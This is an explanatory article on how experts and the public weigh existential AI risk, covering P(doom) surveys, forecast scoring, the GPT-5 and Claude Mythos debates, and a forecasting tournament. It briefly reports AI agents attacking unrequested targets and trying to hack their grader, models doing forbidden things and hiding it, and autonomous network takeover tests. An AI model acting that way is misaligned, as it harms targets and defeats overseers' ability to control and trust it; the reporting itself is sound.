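# How disagreements about advanced AI risk are adjudicated among experts and the public

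## What people disagree about, and why it is hard to settle

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) causes serious harm. The most severe form is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers who fear this mostly worry about systems far more capable than people, which might escape human control or help a few people kill on a vast scale. Other researchers think the danger is remote, or too speculative to deserve much attention compared with the harms AI already causes.

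People who know the technology well disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Axios collected personal estimates in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy put the risk at 99.99% and Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%, while Yann LeCun considered doom a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the same technology, so ignorance of the field can't explain the gap between them. Insiders call such an estimate a person's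 P(doom), and they often give it without defining doom or saying by when it would happen.

A similar gap separates domain experts from superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute brought both groups together in a tournament. The domain experts were chosen for their knowledge of AI or AI risk, while the superforecasters had a record of top accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, the domain experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, the superforecasters put it at 0.38%, and long debate hardly narrowed the difference.

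### Five kinds of disagreement

Some of the spread in risk estimates arises because people interpret the question differently, so two people who expect the same future can give different numbers. Before a 2026 meeting of people who work on existential risk, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 answers in the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%, though the organisers note that such a group leans towards people who already take the risk seriously. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future in which humanity deliberately hands power to a successor species that keeps many human values.

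The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than one in ten of the people alive at the start of that period. This is much easier to check than "doom", but it excludes a loss of control in which nobody dies and includes a disaster that kills a billion people and from which humanity recovers.

Other disagreements concern the speed of progress. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that take over improving AI, so that each generation helps to build a better one. Twenty of them named this among the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more doubtful than researchers at the leading companies that it would lead to explosive growth. The sample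 is small (182 people received an invitation) and can't show how common each view is. The dispute matters because safety measures that take ten years to develop would be ready in time if progress takes thirty years, but not if it takes two.

Fast progress need not alarm people who think capable AI systems will simply do their job. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad outlooks, one of AI as a controllable tool and one of AI as an uncontrollable agent. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to rely on the reassuring argument that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he now places his old arguments among those that specialists have had a reply to for years. The usual reply to this one is that an AI's behaviour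 can be dangerous even if it wants nothing, just as a chess program wins games without wanting to. Gowers remains undecided about the size of the risk.

People also disagree about how well society will respond. According to 80,000 Hours, sceptics tend to see the world as more resilient, and the two camps differ over humanity's ability to coordinate and regulate. Forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel split on this point, with some expecting smaller disasters to bring protective rules before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress deliberately. Someone could agree with the whole statement and still expect governments to build those tools after a bad enough scare.

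Finally, people who agree on all the probabilities may want different things. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) contrasts teams that follow the precautionary principle, which try above all to avoid causing harm by acting, with teams that count harm from action and inaction equally. In its example, a society already spends $10 billion a year watching for asteroids. A team that gives extra weight to existing policy will keep the programme, while a team that only counts expected lives saved will move the money if engineered pandemics look like the bigger threat. With AI, two people might both put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, yet one would halt development while the other would accept the risk for the sake of new medicines.

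In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast to study which of these kinds of disagreement matter most. They used language models to break down what guests said about AI into premises, paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones, and looked for the "root" disagreements in each pair, which are those that do not depend on any other. Beliefs about cause and effect made up 40% of the roots, forecasts 26%, current facts 19%, values 11%, and definitions about 4%. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will increase gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and four of their other disagreements depend on that one.

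A root of this sort is close to what forecasters call a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger dispute, but a guest's stated argument may not be what actually moves the guest. The shares also describe only one podcast, whose guests talk mostly about science and technology. Speakers often leave their values unsaid, and the models had to infer about 42% of the value premises. Koçak and colleagues expect evidence to narrow disputes about forecasts and causes, whereas disputes about definitions and values call for translation or negotiation. With those reservations, the result is fairly hopeful, because most of this quarrel seems to be of a kind that evidence could narrow, provided someone could get that evidence.

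### How a forecast is settled and scored

For ordinary questions there is a well-tried procedure. People write down probabilities in advance, wait, and compare the probabilities with what happened.

Waiting for events helps only if everyone knows what would count. Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether an event has happened, and applying them can lead to results that surprise a newspaper reader. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The question stayed open because the criterion required a restriction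 on initial release, and Anthropic had already released both models.

Once an event has resolved, forecasters need a way to compare their answers. The most common one comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a three-page paper by a US Weather Bureau meteorologist. In its usual modern form, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

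$$\text{score} = (p - o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the stated probability, and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose that Ann gives an event 10%, Bob gives it 25%, and it happens. Ann scores $(0.10 - 1)^2 = 0.81$ and Bob scores $(0.25 - 1)^2 \approx 0.56$, so Bob did better. Had the event not happened, Ann would have won, with 0.01 against about 0.06. Someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. (Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles all these numbers and gives a scale from 0 to 2.)

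Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not game, and this one has the property. If Ann really believes that an event has probability $q$ but announces $p$, the score she should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

and that is smallest when $p = q$. Her best move is to report what she believes.

A long series of forecasts also allows a check on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. Brier checked 85 real forecasts and found them markedly overconfident. When the stated chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained about half the time. But a forecaster who quotes the long-run average every day will be well calibrated and still of little use to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. To get a good Brier score, a forecaster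 must also tell wet days from dry ones. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale, while the actual forecasts scored a better 0.19.

### Why this breaks down for a one-off catastrophe

Judging forecasters by their results requires repetition. If Ann gives an event a 10% chance, Bob gives it 25%, and it happens, Bob scores better but may have been lucky. Only many similar questions would show whether such events happen closer to 10% or 25% of the time, and existential catastrophe doesn't allow for that kind of repeated test.

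Take a sceptic who gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a worried expert who gives 20%. Suppose that 2100 arrives and humanity is fine. The sceptic had given that outcome a probability of 0.999 and the expert 0.8, so the evidence favours the sceptic by

$$\frac{0.999}{0.8} \approx 1.25$$

to 1. An onlooker who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now lean towards the sceptic by about 56% to 44%. That is a very small shift for some seventy years of waiting. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 14 independent trials of the same kind, and there is one Earth.

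A catastrophe would be far more informative, favouring the expert by 0.2/0.001, or 200 to 1. But if it caused extinction, nobody would be left to judge who was right, and after a lesser catastrophe, the evidence would come too late to help prevent it.

Karger and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such risks, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. It separates small probabilities much better than the Brier score does. If an event happens after forecasts of 0.1% and 1%, the Brier scores are nearly equal (0.998 and 0.980), while the logarithmic scores are −6.9 and −4.6. A forecaster who said 0% gets minus infinity, which no later score can offset. The logarithmic score therefore penalises overconfidence better, but it still can't be calculated until the outcome is known, and if humanity survives, the sceptic's and the expert's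 scores differ by only the logarithm of 1.25, about 0.22.

Real statements about AI risk are often harder to score than this example. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) mentions two. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but named no period, so humanity's survival to any given date can't count against his forecast. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so his forecast would no longer apply if there were any serious regulation. Anthropic's head of alignment science gave a clearer forecast, with an event and a deadline, when he wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) attacks that figure for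 sounding more scientific than it is. Yet even if he had said exactly 10%, survival to 2036 would favour a sceptic's 0.1% over his number by only 1.11 to 1.

Heeding a warning can also remove the evidence that would show whether it was right. If governments slow AI down on a worried expert's advice and nothing terrible happens, a sceptic will say there was never any danger and the expert will say the slowdown worked. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on these probabilities at all.

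### Five substitutes for the missing outcome

Anyone who wants to adjudicate the dispute now, before the outcome is known, has to rely on near-term questions, track records, agreed measurements, other people's judgments or better-defined terms.

Near-term questions are about events that people think are connected with the long-run danger and that will either happen or not within a few years. According to Karger and colleagues, questions that resolve quickly tend to be of doubtful relevance, while the plainly relevant ones take decades. A good question must also be one on which the two sides give different forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups expect such an event, so if it happened, it would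 do little to show which of them is right about extinction.

An onlooker can use track records to decide whom to trust, which is the argument for listening to superforecasters. Karger and colleagues expected these generalists to forecast more accurately than specialists, who tend to predict too many of the events that their own theories favour. They also suspected that specialists would be better at choosing which warning signs to watch. But success at predicting elections a few months ahead may be weak evidence of skill at predicting the course of a new technology over seventy years.

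Agreed measurements give people who disagree about AI's future a shared way to assess its present state. Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed proposed measuring the length of the software or research tasks that an AI system can finish on its own, which they expected to grow from an hour or two to forty hours or more. This measure bears directly on the dispute about how fast AI is progressing, but much less on whether a system that can work alone for forty hours is dangerous. People can also argue about its construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what they take it to measure.

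When forecasts can't be scored against an outcome, they can be scored against other people's judgments, an approach known as intersubjective resolution. Karger and colleagues favour a version called reciprocal scoring, in which organisers randomly assign proven forecasters to separate teams and each team predicts the other's median answer. The teams learn within days how well they did, even on a question about 2100. If everyone expects the others to think hard and answer honestly, the best strategy is to do the same. But if the teams share a blind spot, they can predict each other accurately and all be wrong. The inventors call the method a silver standard and want people to judge it by its statistical performance, for instance by how well it predicts things that can be checked.

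Defining terms more precisely shows how much of a disagreement is real, though it doesn't settle what will happen. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist Ezra Karger explains that the tournament's organisers split "existential catastrophe" into extinction and a broader catastrophic risk and asked about each. Two people who put the chance of "doom" at 5% and 30% may agree about extinction and differ only over whether a comfortable world run by machines counts as doom. Or they may find that they meant the same thing by "doom" and disagree about how likely it is.

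## Why public debate swings between dismissal and alarm: GPT-5 in 2025 and Claude Mythos in 2026

Most people never see a scored forecast about AI. They hear about new products, and the impression they get can change quickly. In August 2025, the disappointing release of GPT-5 by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, convinced some commentators that AI was overhyped. Eight months later, its rival Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it would not sell to the public because it was so good at breaking into computers, and people soon argued about how frightened to be.

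### GPT-5 disappoints

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. On launch day, AP News' *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a potential barometer for whether AI hype is justified* (2025) described the release as a closely watched measure of whether AI was "advancing rapidly or hitting a plateau". OpenAI had raised expectations by calling GPT-5 the smartest model ever and comparing it to a team of PhD-level experts, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman Touted GPT-5 as Revolutionary*.

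Gary Marcus, an emeritus psychology professor and frequent critic of the industry, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", while the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called it "phenomenal" (Understanding AI quotes both). Some people who worry about AI risk were lukewarm too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rates it "a good, but not great, model" in *GPT-5 failed the hype test*. A columnist whom taimurkazmi quotes in *OpenAI's GPT-5 Release Fails to Meet Expectations, Diminishing AI Hype* went further, saying the idea that AI was on its way to outthinking humans, and perhaps threatening them, "came to a screeching halt Aug. 7".

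Much of the disappointment had little to do with the pace of AI progress. Futurism reported that users disliked GPT-5's "cold" manner so much that OpenAI brought back older models for paying customers and promised to make the new one friendlier. Others complained about usage limits and misleading graphs at the launch. OpenAI had also designed GPT-5 partly to simplify its product line. In February, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company wanted to replace a confusing menu of models with a single system. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that hardly anyone had been using the slower "thinking" models, which had been available for nearly a year. GPT-5 switched to one automatically when a question seemed to need it, and use of these models rose sharply.

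Understanding AI judged GPT-5 a solid system that matched or beat its competitors, though *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that it scored 9.9% on one set of visual puzzles, against 16% for the rival model Grok 4. The same article recounts that OpenAI had released another strong model, o3, in April, after delaying GPT-5. Anyone who followed the field therefore compared GPT-5 with a four-month-old model and saw a modest step. If OpenAI had not released o3, the same GPT-5 would probably have looked like a large jump from GPT-4.

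Narayanan and Kapoor gained readers from the disappointment with GPT-5, which they found strange. They expect AI to change society slowly even if its capabilities keep improving fast, so neither a weak product nor a breakthrough should affect whether people agree with them. If one product update could change people's minds about the whole future of AI, they asked, how good had their evidence been before?

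### Anthropic withholds Mythos, then the government steps in

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, would use it to find and fix security flaws, and more than 40 others got access. Anthropic reported that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

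The maintainers had fixed that flaw, so Anthropic could describe it. For many of the others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the details. Once a fix is out and Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the company had them in April. This is a sensible way to avoid helping attackers in the meantime, but it left outsiders unable to check most of the claim at the time.

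The software developer Simon Willison accepted the announcement, writing in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". Others considered it marketing. Yann LeCun dismissed the "Mythos drama" as "BS from self-delusion" in a post of 9 April that NewsX reproduced. The computer scientist Cal Newport made a more detailed case in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* He wrote that AI models had been finding security flaws for years, and that Mythos had improved on Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, by about sixteen percentage points on a well-known cybersecurity test (83.1% against 66.6%). He called this solid incremental progress. The same scores can also be described as a halving of the failure rate, from 33.4% to 16.9%.

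On 9 June, Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. It also launched Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, for trusted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had judged no existing safeguards sufficient. The release is consistent with both Anthropic's stated plan to build better safeguards and then release models of this class, and the suspicion that the April announcement was an advertisement.

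Three days later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic cut off every customer to comply.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order, so the reasons for it come from other people's accounts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details. The company believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that essentially involved asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic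 had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and it argued that other companies' public models could find them too. It wrote that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases across the industry. Reuters obtained the letter and reported a broader worry, that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*).

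The department withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had warned of the danger in April while critics called for calm, but when the government acted on a danger in June, Anthropic argued that what officials had seen was unremarkable.

### What each group counts as evidence

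The Mythos dispute was hard to follow partly because the people in it were measuring different things.

AI companies describe danger in terms of capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for extra scrutiny or precautions under a company's own safety framework. Anthropic's framework has one for a model that speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Developers report a new model's abilities and safety tests in a long document called a system card. In the Mythos system card, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the AI research threshold, though it was less sure than for any earlier model, and concluded that "catastrophic risks remain low". According to a footnote, the framework had not required Anthropic to withhold Mythos, so the company made one of its best-known safety decisions outside the system it had built for such decisions.

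People who follow AI safety closely drew opposite lessons from that footnote. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, one reading was that the framework had failed to stop a dangerous model. A commenter replied that Mythos had passed stricter checks than any predecessor, and that Anthropic was limiting access because of one specific threat.

Most of the evidence behind a system card comes from the company that made the model. Mythos did so well on many of the objectively scored tests that the results were no longer very informative, so Anthropic fell back on trends and staff reports, which it described as "inherently subjective". Outside groups also tested the model, but Anthropic decides what to publish, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged in September: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario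 Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Discussing risk in terms of thresholds also leaves largely open whether anybody should be building such systems at all.

Outside evaluators give a model defined tasks and count how many it completes. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute had also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of human work, to take over. Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, but on average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

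Those results can look like a leap or like steady improvement, because finishing a long chain of steps depends heavily on reliability at each step. In an idealised chain of 32 equally hard steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish $0.9^{32}$, or about 3%, of its attempts. At 96% per step, it will finish about 27%. Real steps vary in difficulty, but a fairly small improvement in reliability can similarly turn an attack that almost never works into one that often does.

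The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize Mythos for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. Journalists chose different parts of the evaluation to emphasize. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* presented it as a warning, whereas Quinn wrote that the question was still unsettled. In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second one that the April version had failed (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). These results settled some of the doubts about Mythos's skill, but they could not show how many criminals would get hold of such a model or how much damage they would do.

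Think tanks try to estimate such effects with expert surveys and scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast Americans' cybercrime losses as reported to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is fast. These forecasts account for what criminals and defenders do as well as what models can do, but they rest on judgment, and experts can draw opposite conclusions from the same event. When the panel considered how soon a major government would restrict a model's release, forecasters who expected early action took the withholding of Mythos as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected late action argued that governments don't need to restrict releases if companies hold models back voluntarily.

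AI 2027 imagines AI taking over AI research and soon outstripping humans. Unlike a median forecast, a scenario like this shows readers how one development might lead to another, but seeing one path in detail may make them forget the others. Narayanan and Kapoor credit Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, with eerily accurate predictions about the technology in a 2021 scenario for 2026. They add that his predictions about its effects on society were mostly wrong, as he has acknowledged.

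Advocates who fear the worst talk about superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), extinction and P(doom). Their case rests mainly on arguments about systems that don't exist yet, supported by warning signs in existing ones. The hacking results in the Mythos system card may have worried them less than its reports of rare cases in which Anthropic's models did things they were clearly not allowed to do, and even rarer ones in which the models seemed to hide it. Anthropic also found it "alarming" that the world seemed on course to build superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms. But nobody has a rule for converting a 73% success rate on hacking challenges into a change in P(doom). Terms built around extinction are also poorly suited to describing a disaster that shuts down hospitals for a month but doesn't threaten humanity's survival.

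Critics look for exaggeration and for who profits from it. They want independent confirmation, and many would rather discuss the harms AI does today. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told the Guardian that Anthropic had not substantiated its claims, according to a summary in Claw Times. Her complaint was fair before outsiders had tested the model. A security veteran objected that fixing flaws was a bigger problem than finding them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*). But calling a claim "hype" means only that it goes beyond the evidence, which leaves open how large the risk is. Calling progress incremental leaves the same question open unless the critic also says how many more increments would be cause for concern.

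### Why the mood swung

One explanation is that people treat a single release as a verdict on a whole thesis. This fits GPT-5 very well, since reporters had presented its release as a test in advance and some commentators then declared a result. It fits Mythos less well, because most of the alarm in April was about something specific that the model could apparently do, and the AI Security Institute soon confirmed part of it. Even so, if a weak GPT-5 had been good evidence of a plateau, a strong Mythos should have counted against one, and leading sceptics don't seem to have taken it that way. Marcus, who had called GPT-5 overhyped, said in April that Amodei "seems to have graduated from the same school of hype and exaggeration" as Altman.

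Marcus was dismissive both times, and Mowshowitz could find GPT-5 merely good while still worrying about AI. This consistency suggests that the swing was partly a change in who was getting attention. Reporters turn to sceptics after a disappointing launch and to worried commentators after a frightening one, so coverage can swing while individual opinions hardly change. Two episodes and a few well-known commentators aren't enough to prove this.

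Arguments about motives played a much larger part in the Mythos case because the model was held back, leaving people with little else to argue about. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to exaggerate GPT-5, but anyone with an internet connection could try it. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI risk, argued that Anthropic was giving up a lot of money by withholding Mythos, which would make its fears more credible. A critic replied in *Against Credulous AI Hype* that the model might not have been ready, and that the claims would build excitement before the company sold shares to the public. Real fear and a wish for publicity could both have led to the same announcement, so it was poor evidence of Anthropic's motives. The institute made more progress by setting motives aside. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* describes the institute's job as finding out whether Mythos was a real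 step up in hacking ability, whatever Anthropic's reasons for saying so.

Ambiguous words confused the debate in both cases. "Underwhelming" could mean that GPT-5 had a cold tone, that it scored a few points below a rival on puzzles, or that progress in AI as a whole was slowing. In the Mythos debate, the ambiguous word was "catastrophic". Anthropic's framework reserves it for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence. Its separate policy for complying with regulations also uses it for a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity. A Mythos-assisted attack on a power grid could therefore meet the compliance policy's definition while falling far short of the Institute's. A reader who heard only that a company had built something too dangerous to release could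 easily mistake a warning about cyberattacks for a warning about the end of the world.

Finally, the public pays more attention to incidents than to gradual change. GPT-5 and Mythos were both sudden news, while the institute's record of gradually improving hacking scores since 2023 drew far less notice. This explains the timing of the swings better than their direction. Reacting to incidents isn't always a mistake, because they can reveal things that tests missed. Amodei gave an incident as one of his two reasons for changing his mind about how fast the industry should go.

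### The industry asks to slow down, and David Sacks objects

In the incident, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) stressed that the agents had gone after targets nobody asked them to attack and had tried to hack the system that graded their work. They did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. His other reason was that AI had become much better at helping to build its own successors, a trend he thought could outrun people's ability to understand and control it.

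He had opposed the 2023 calls for a pause because, he wrote, models were then so weak that studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now, he argued, researchers could make good use of an extra year or two. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading AI company with the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that governments seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators.

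*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk agreed within an hour, Altman soon after, and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, by evening. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, did not agree. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he would take the whole thing for an election-season stunt or a bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules written to suit itself.

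Sacks and others also argued that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei partly agreed, writing that democracies would fall behind if they slowed down by more than their lead over authoritarian rivals. The remaining dispute is about how large that lead is and whether China would ever join an agreement, and evidence could narrow it, at least in principle.

Some critics shared the suspicion of capture but wanted the opposite remedy. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wanted the government to regulate AI without leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Dave Karpf, who writes about the technology industry, objected to Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He argued that bank regulators are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, and that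 the evaluators would not have this backing. He also observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. Two months later, with no new law expected, Amodei (2026) called for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejected a pause, arguing that AI's benefits are great and that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first. He wanted Congress to require risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators, and to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. He also wanted the government to have the power to block training or release. On the same day Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence. They warned that people might be unable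 to control even a perfectly well-behaved system if it were far beyond their understanding.

By then, Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks, which partly met Sacks's dare. Sacks still called the new plan obvious regulatory capture. He argued that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while the many small companies that build custom models can't (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

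Sacks's objection about costs is a better argument than the charge about motives, because it would hold even if Amodei were entirely sincere. How far it applies depends on whom the law covers. Amodei's outline is for frontier AI, the most advanced models, and a law limited to those would spare most of the businesses Sacks has in mind. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, which people can download and strip of their safeguards. The more of these a law covered, the stronger his objection would become.

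## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022, 169 people wrote down probabilities, defended them to people who disagreed, and then waited for scores. Commentators on GPT-5 and Mythos rarely had to do all of this. The estimates of 3% and 0.38% for AI-caused extinction come from the tournament.

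The idea for the tournament dates from 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his own estimates of the risks to humanity, and many people quoted the table because they had nothing better. Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research had identified the superforecasters, wanted to know what a large group of informed people would say. Karger describes the tournament's design in *#200* by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

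About half of the participants were superforecasters. The others were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. About 500 people applied, and analysts reviewed their publications and work histories to decide who counted as an expert and in which field. The organisers accepted more experts on AI than on climate change because they had more questions about AI.

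They also spent about six months on definitions. A catastrophe meant more than 10% of the world's population dying within five years, and extinction meant the population falling below 5,000. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades, so perhaps nothing in recorded history would qualify as a catastrophe.

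Participants began in June 2022 by forecasting alone. Superforecasters then worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. The organisers next merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the last stage, everyone could see the other teams' forecasts and revise their own. Participants explained their forecasts in writing throughout and produced more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes.

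### Paying people for forecasts about 2100

For questions that would resolve soon, the organisers held money in escrow and promised bonuses in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, which, like the Brier score, rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. A small payment in 2100 would not motivate anyone to think harder in 2022, so the long-range questions used a different incentive. Each participant gave their own estimate and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and only the predictions could earn money.

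This is a form of reciprocal scoring, and a little algebra shows where its incentive runs out. Suppose that Ann has to predict the superforecasters' median answer $m$, that she announces $r$, and that her penalty is the squared error. The penalty she should expect is

$$\mathbb{E}[(r-m)^2] = (r-\mathbb{E}[m])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(m)$$

She can't affect the second term, so she does best by reporting $\mathbb{E}[m]$, the answer she expects the group to give. Her own belief about AI isn't in the formula. If she thinks the risk is 20% and expects superforecasters to say 1%, she scores best by writing 1%. The scheme rewards her for predicting how a careful group will reason, which may well require thinking carefully about the question herself, but it can't reward her for noticing something the group will miss.

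The choice of group matters a great deal for the same reason. In Karger's example, someone who had to predict how a random person in New York would answer a complex question might do best to say 50%, whatever the truth.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on short-range questions with checkable answers, using three groups of about 500 members of the public. One group gave its opinion without payment for accuracy, another earned money for being close to the truth, and the third earned money for being close to what superforecasters would say. Both paid groups beat the unpaid one and were about equally accurate. This gives reciprocal scoring some support, but predicting superforecasters' answers is a reasonable way to predict the truth on short-range questions because superforecasters have a proven record on them. They have no such record on extinction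 by 2100.

The tournament's headline figures are the participants' own estimates, so they don't depend on the method. But the participants had no financial reason to make them accurate.

### What the two groups expected

The table gives each group's median estimate for 2100. In the rows about a particular danger, "domain experts" means the experts on that danger.

| By 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
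|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, all causes | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction, all causes | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
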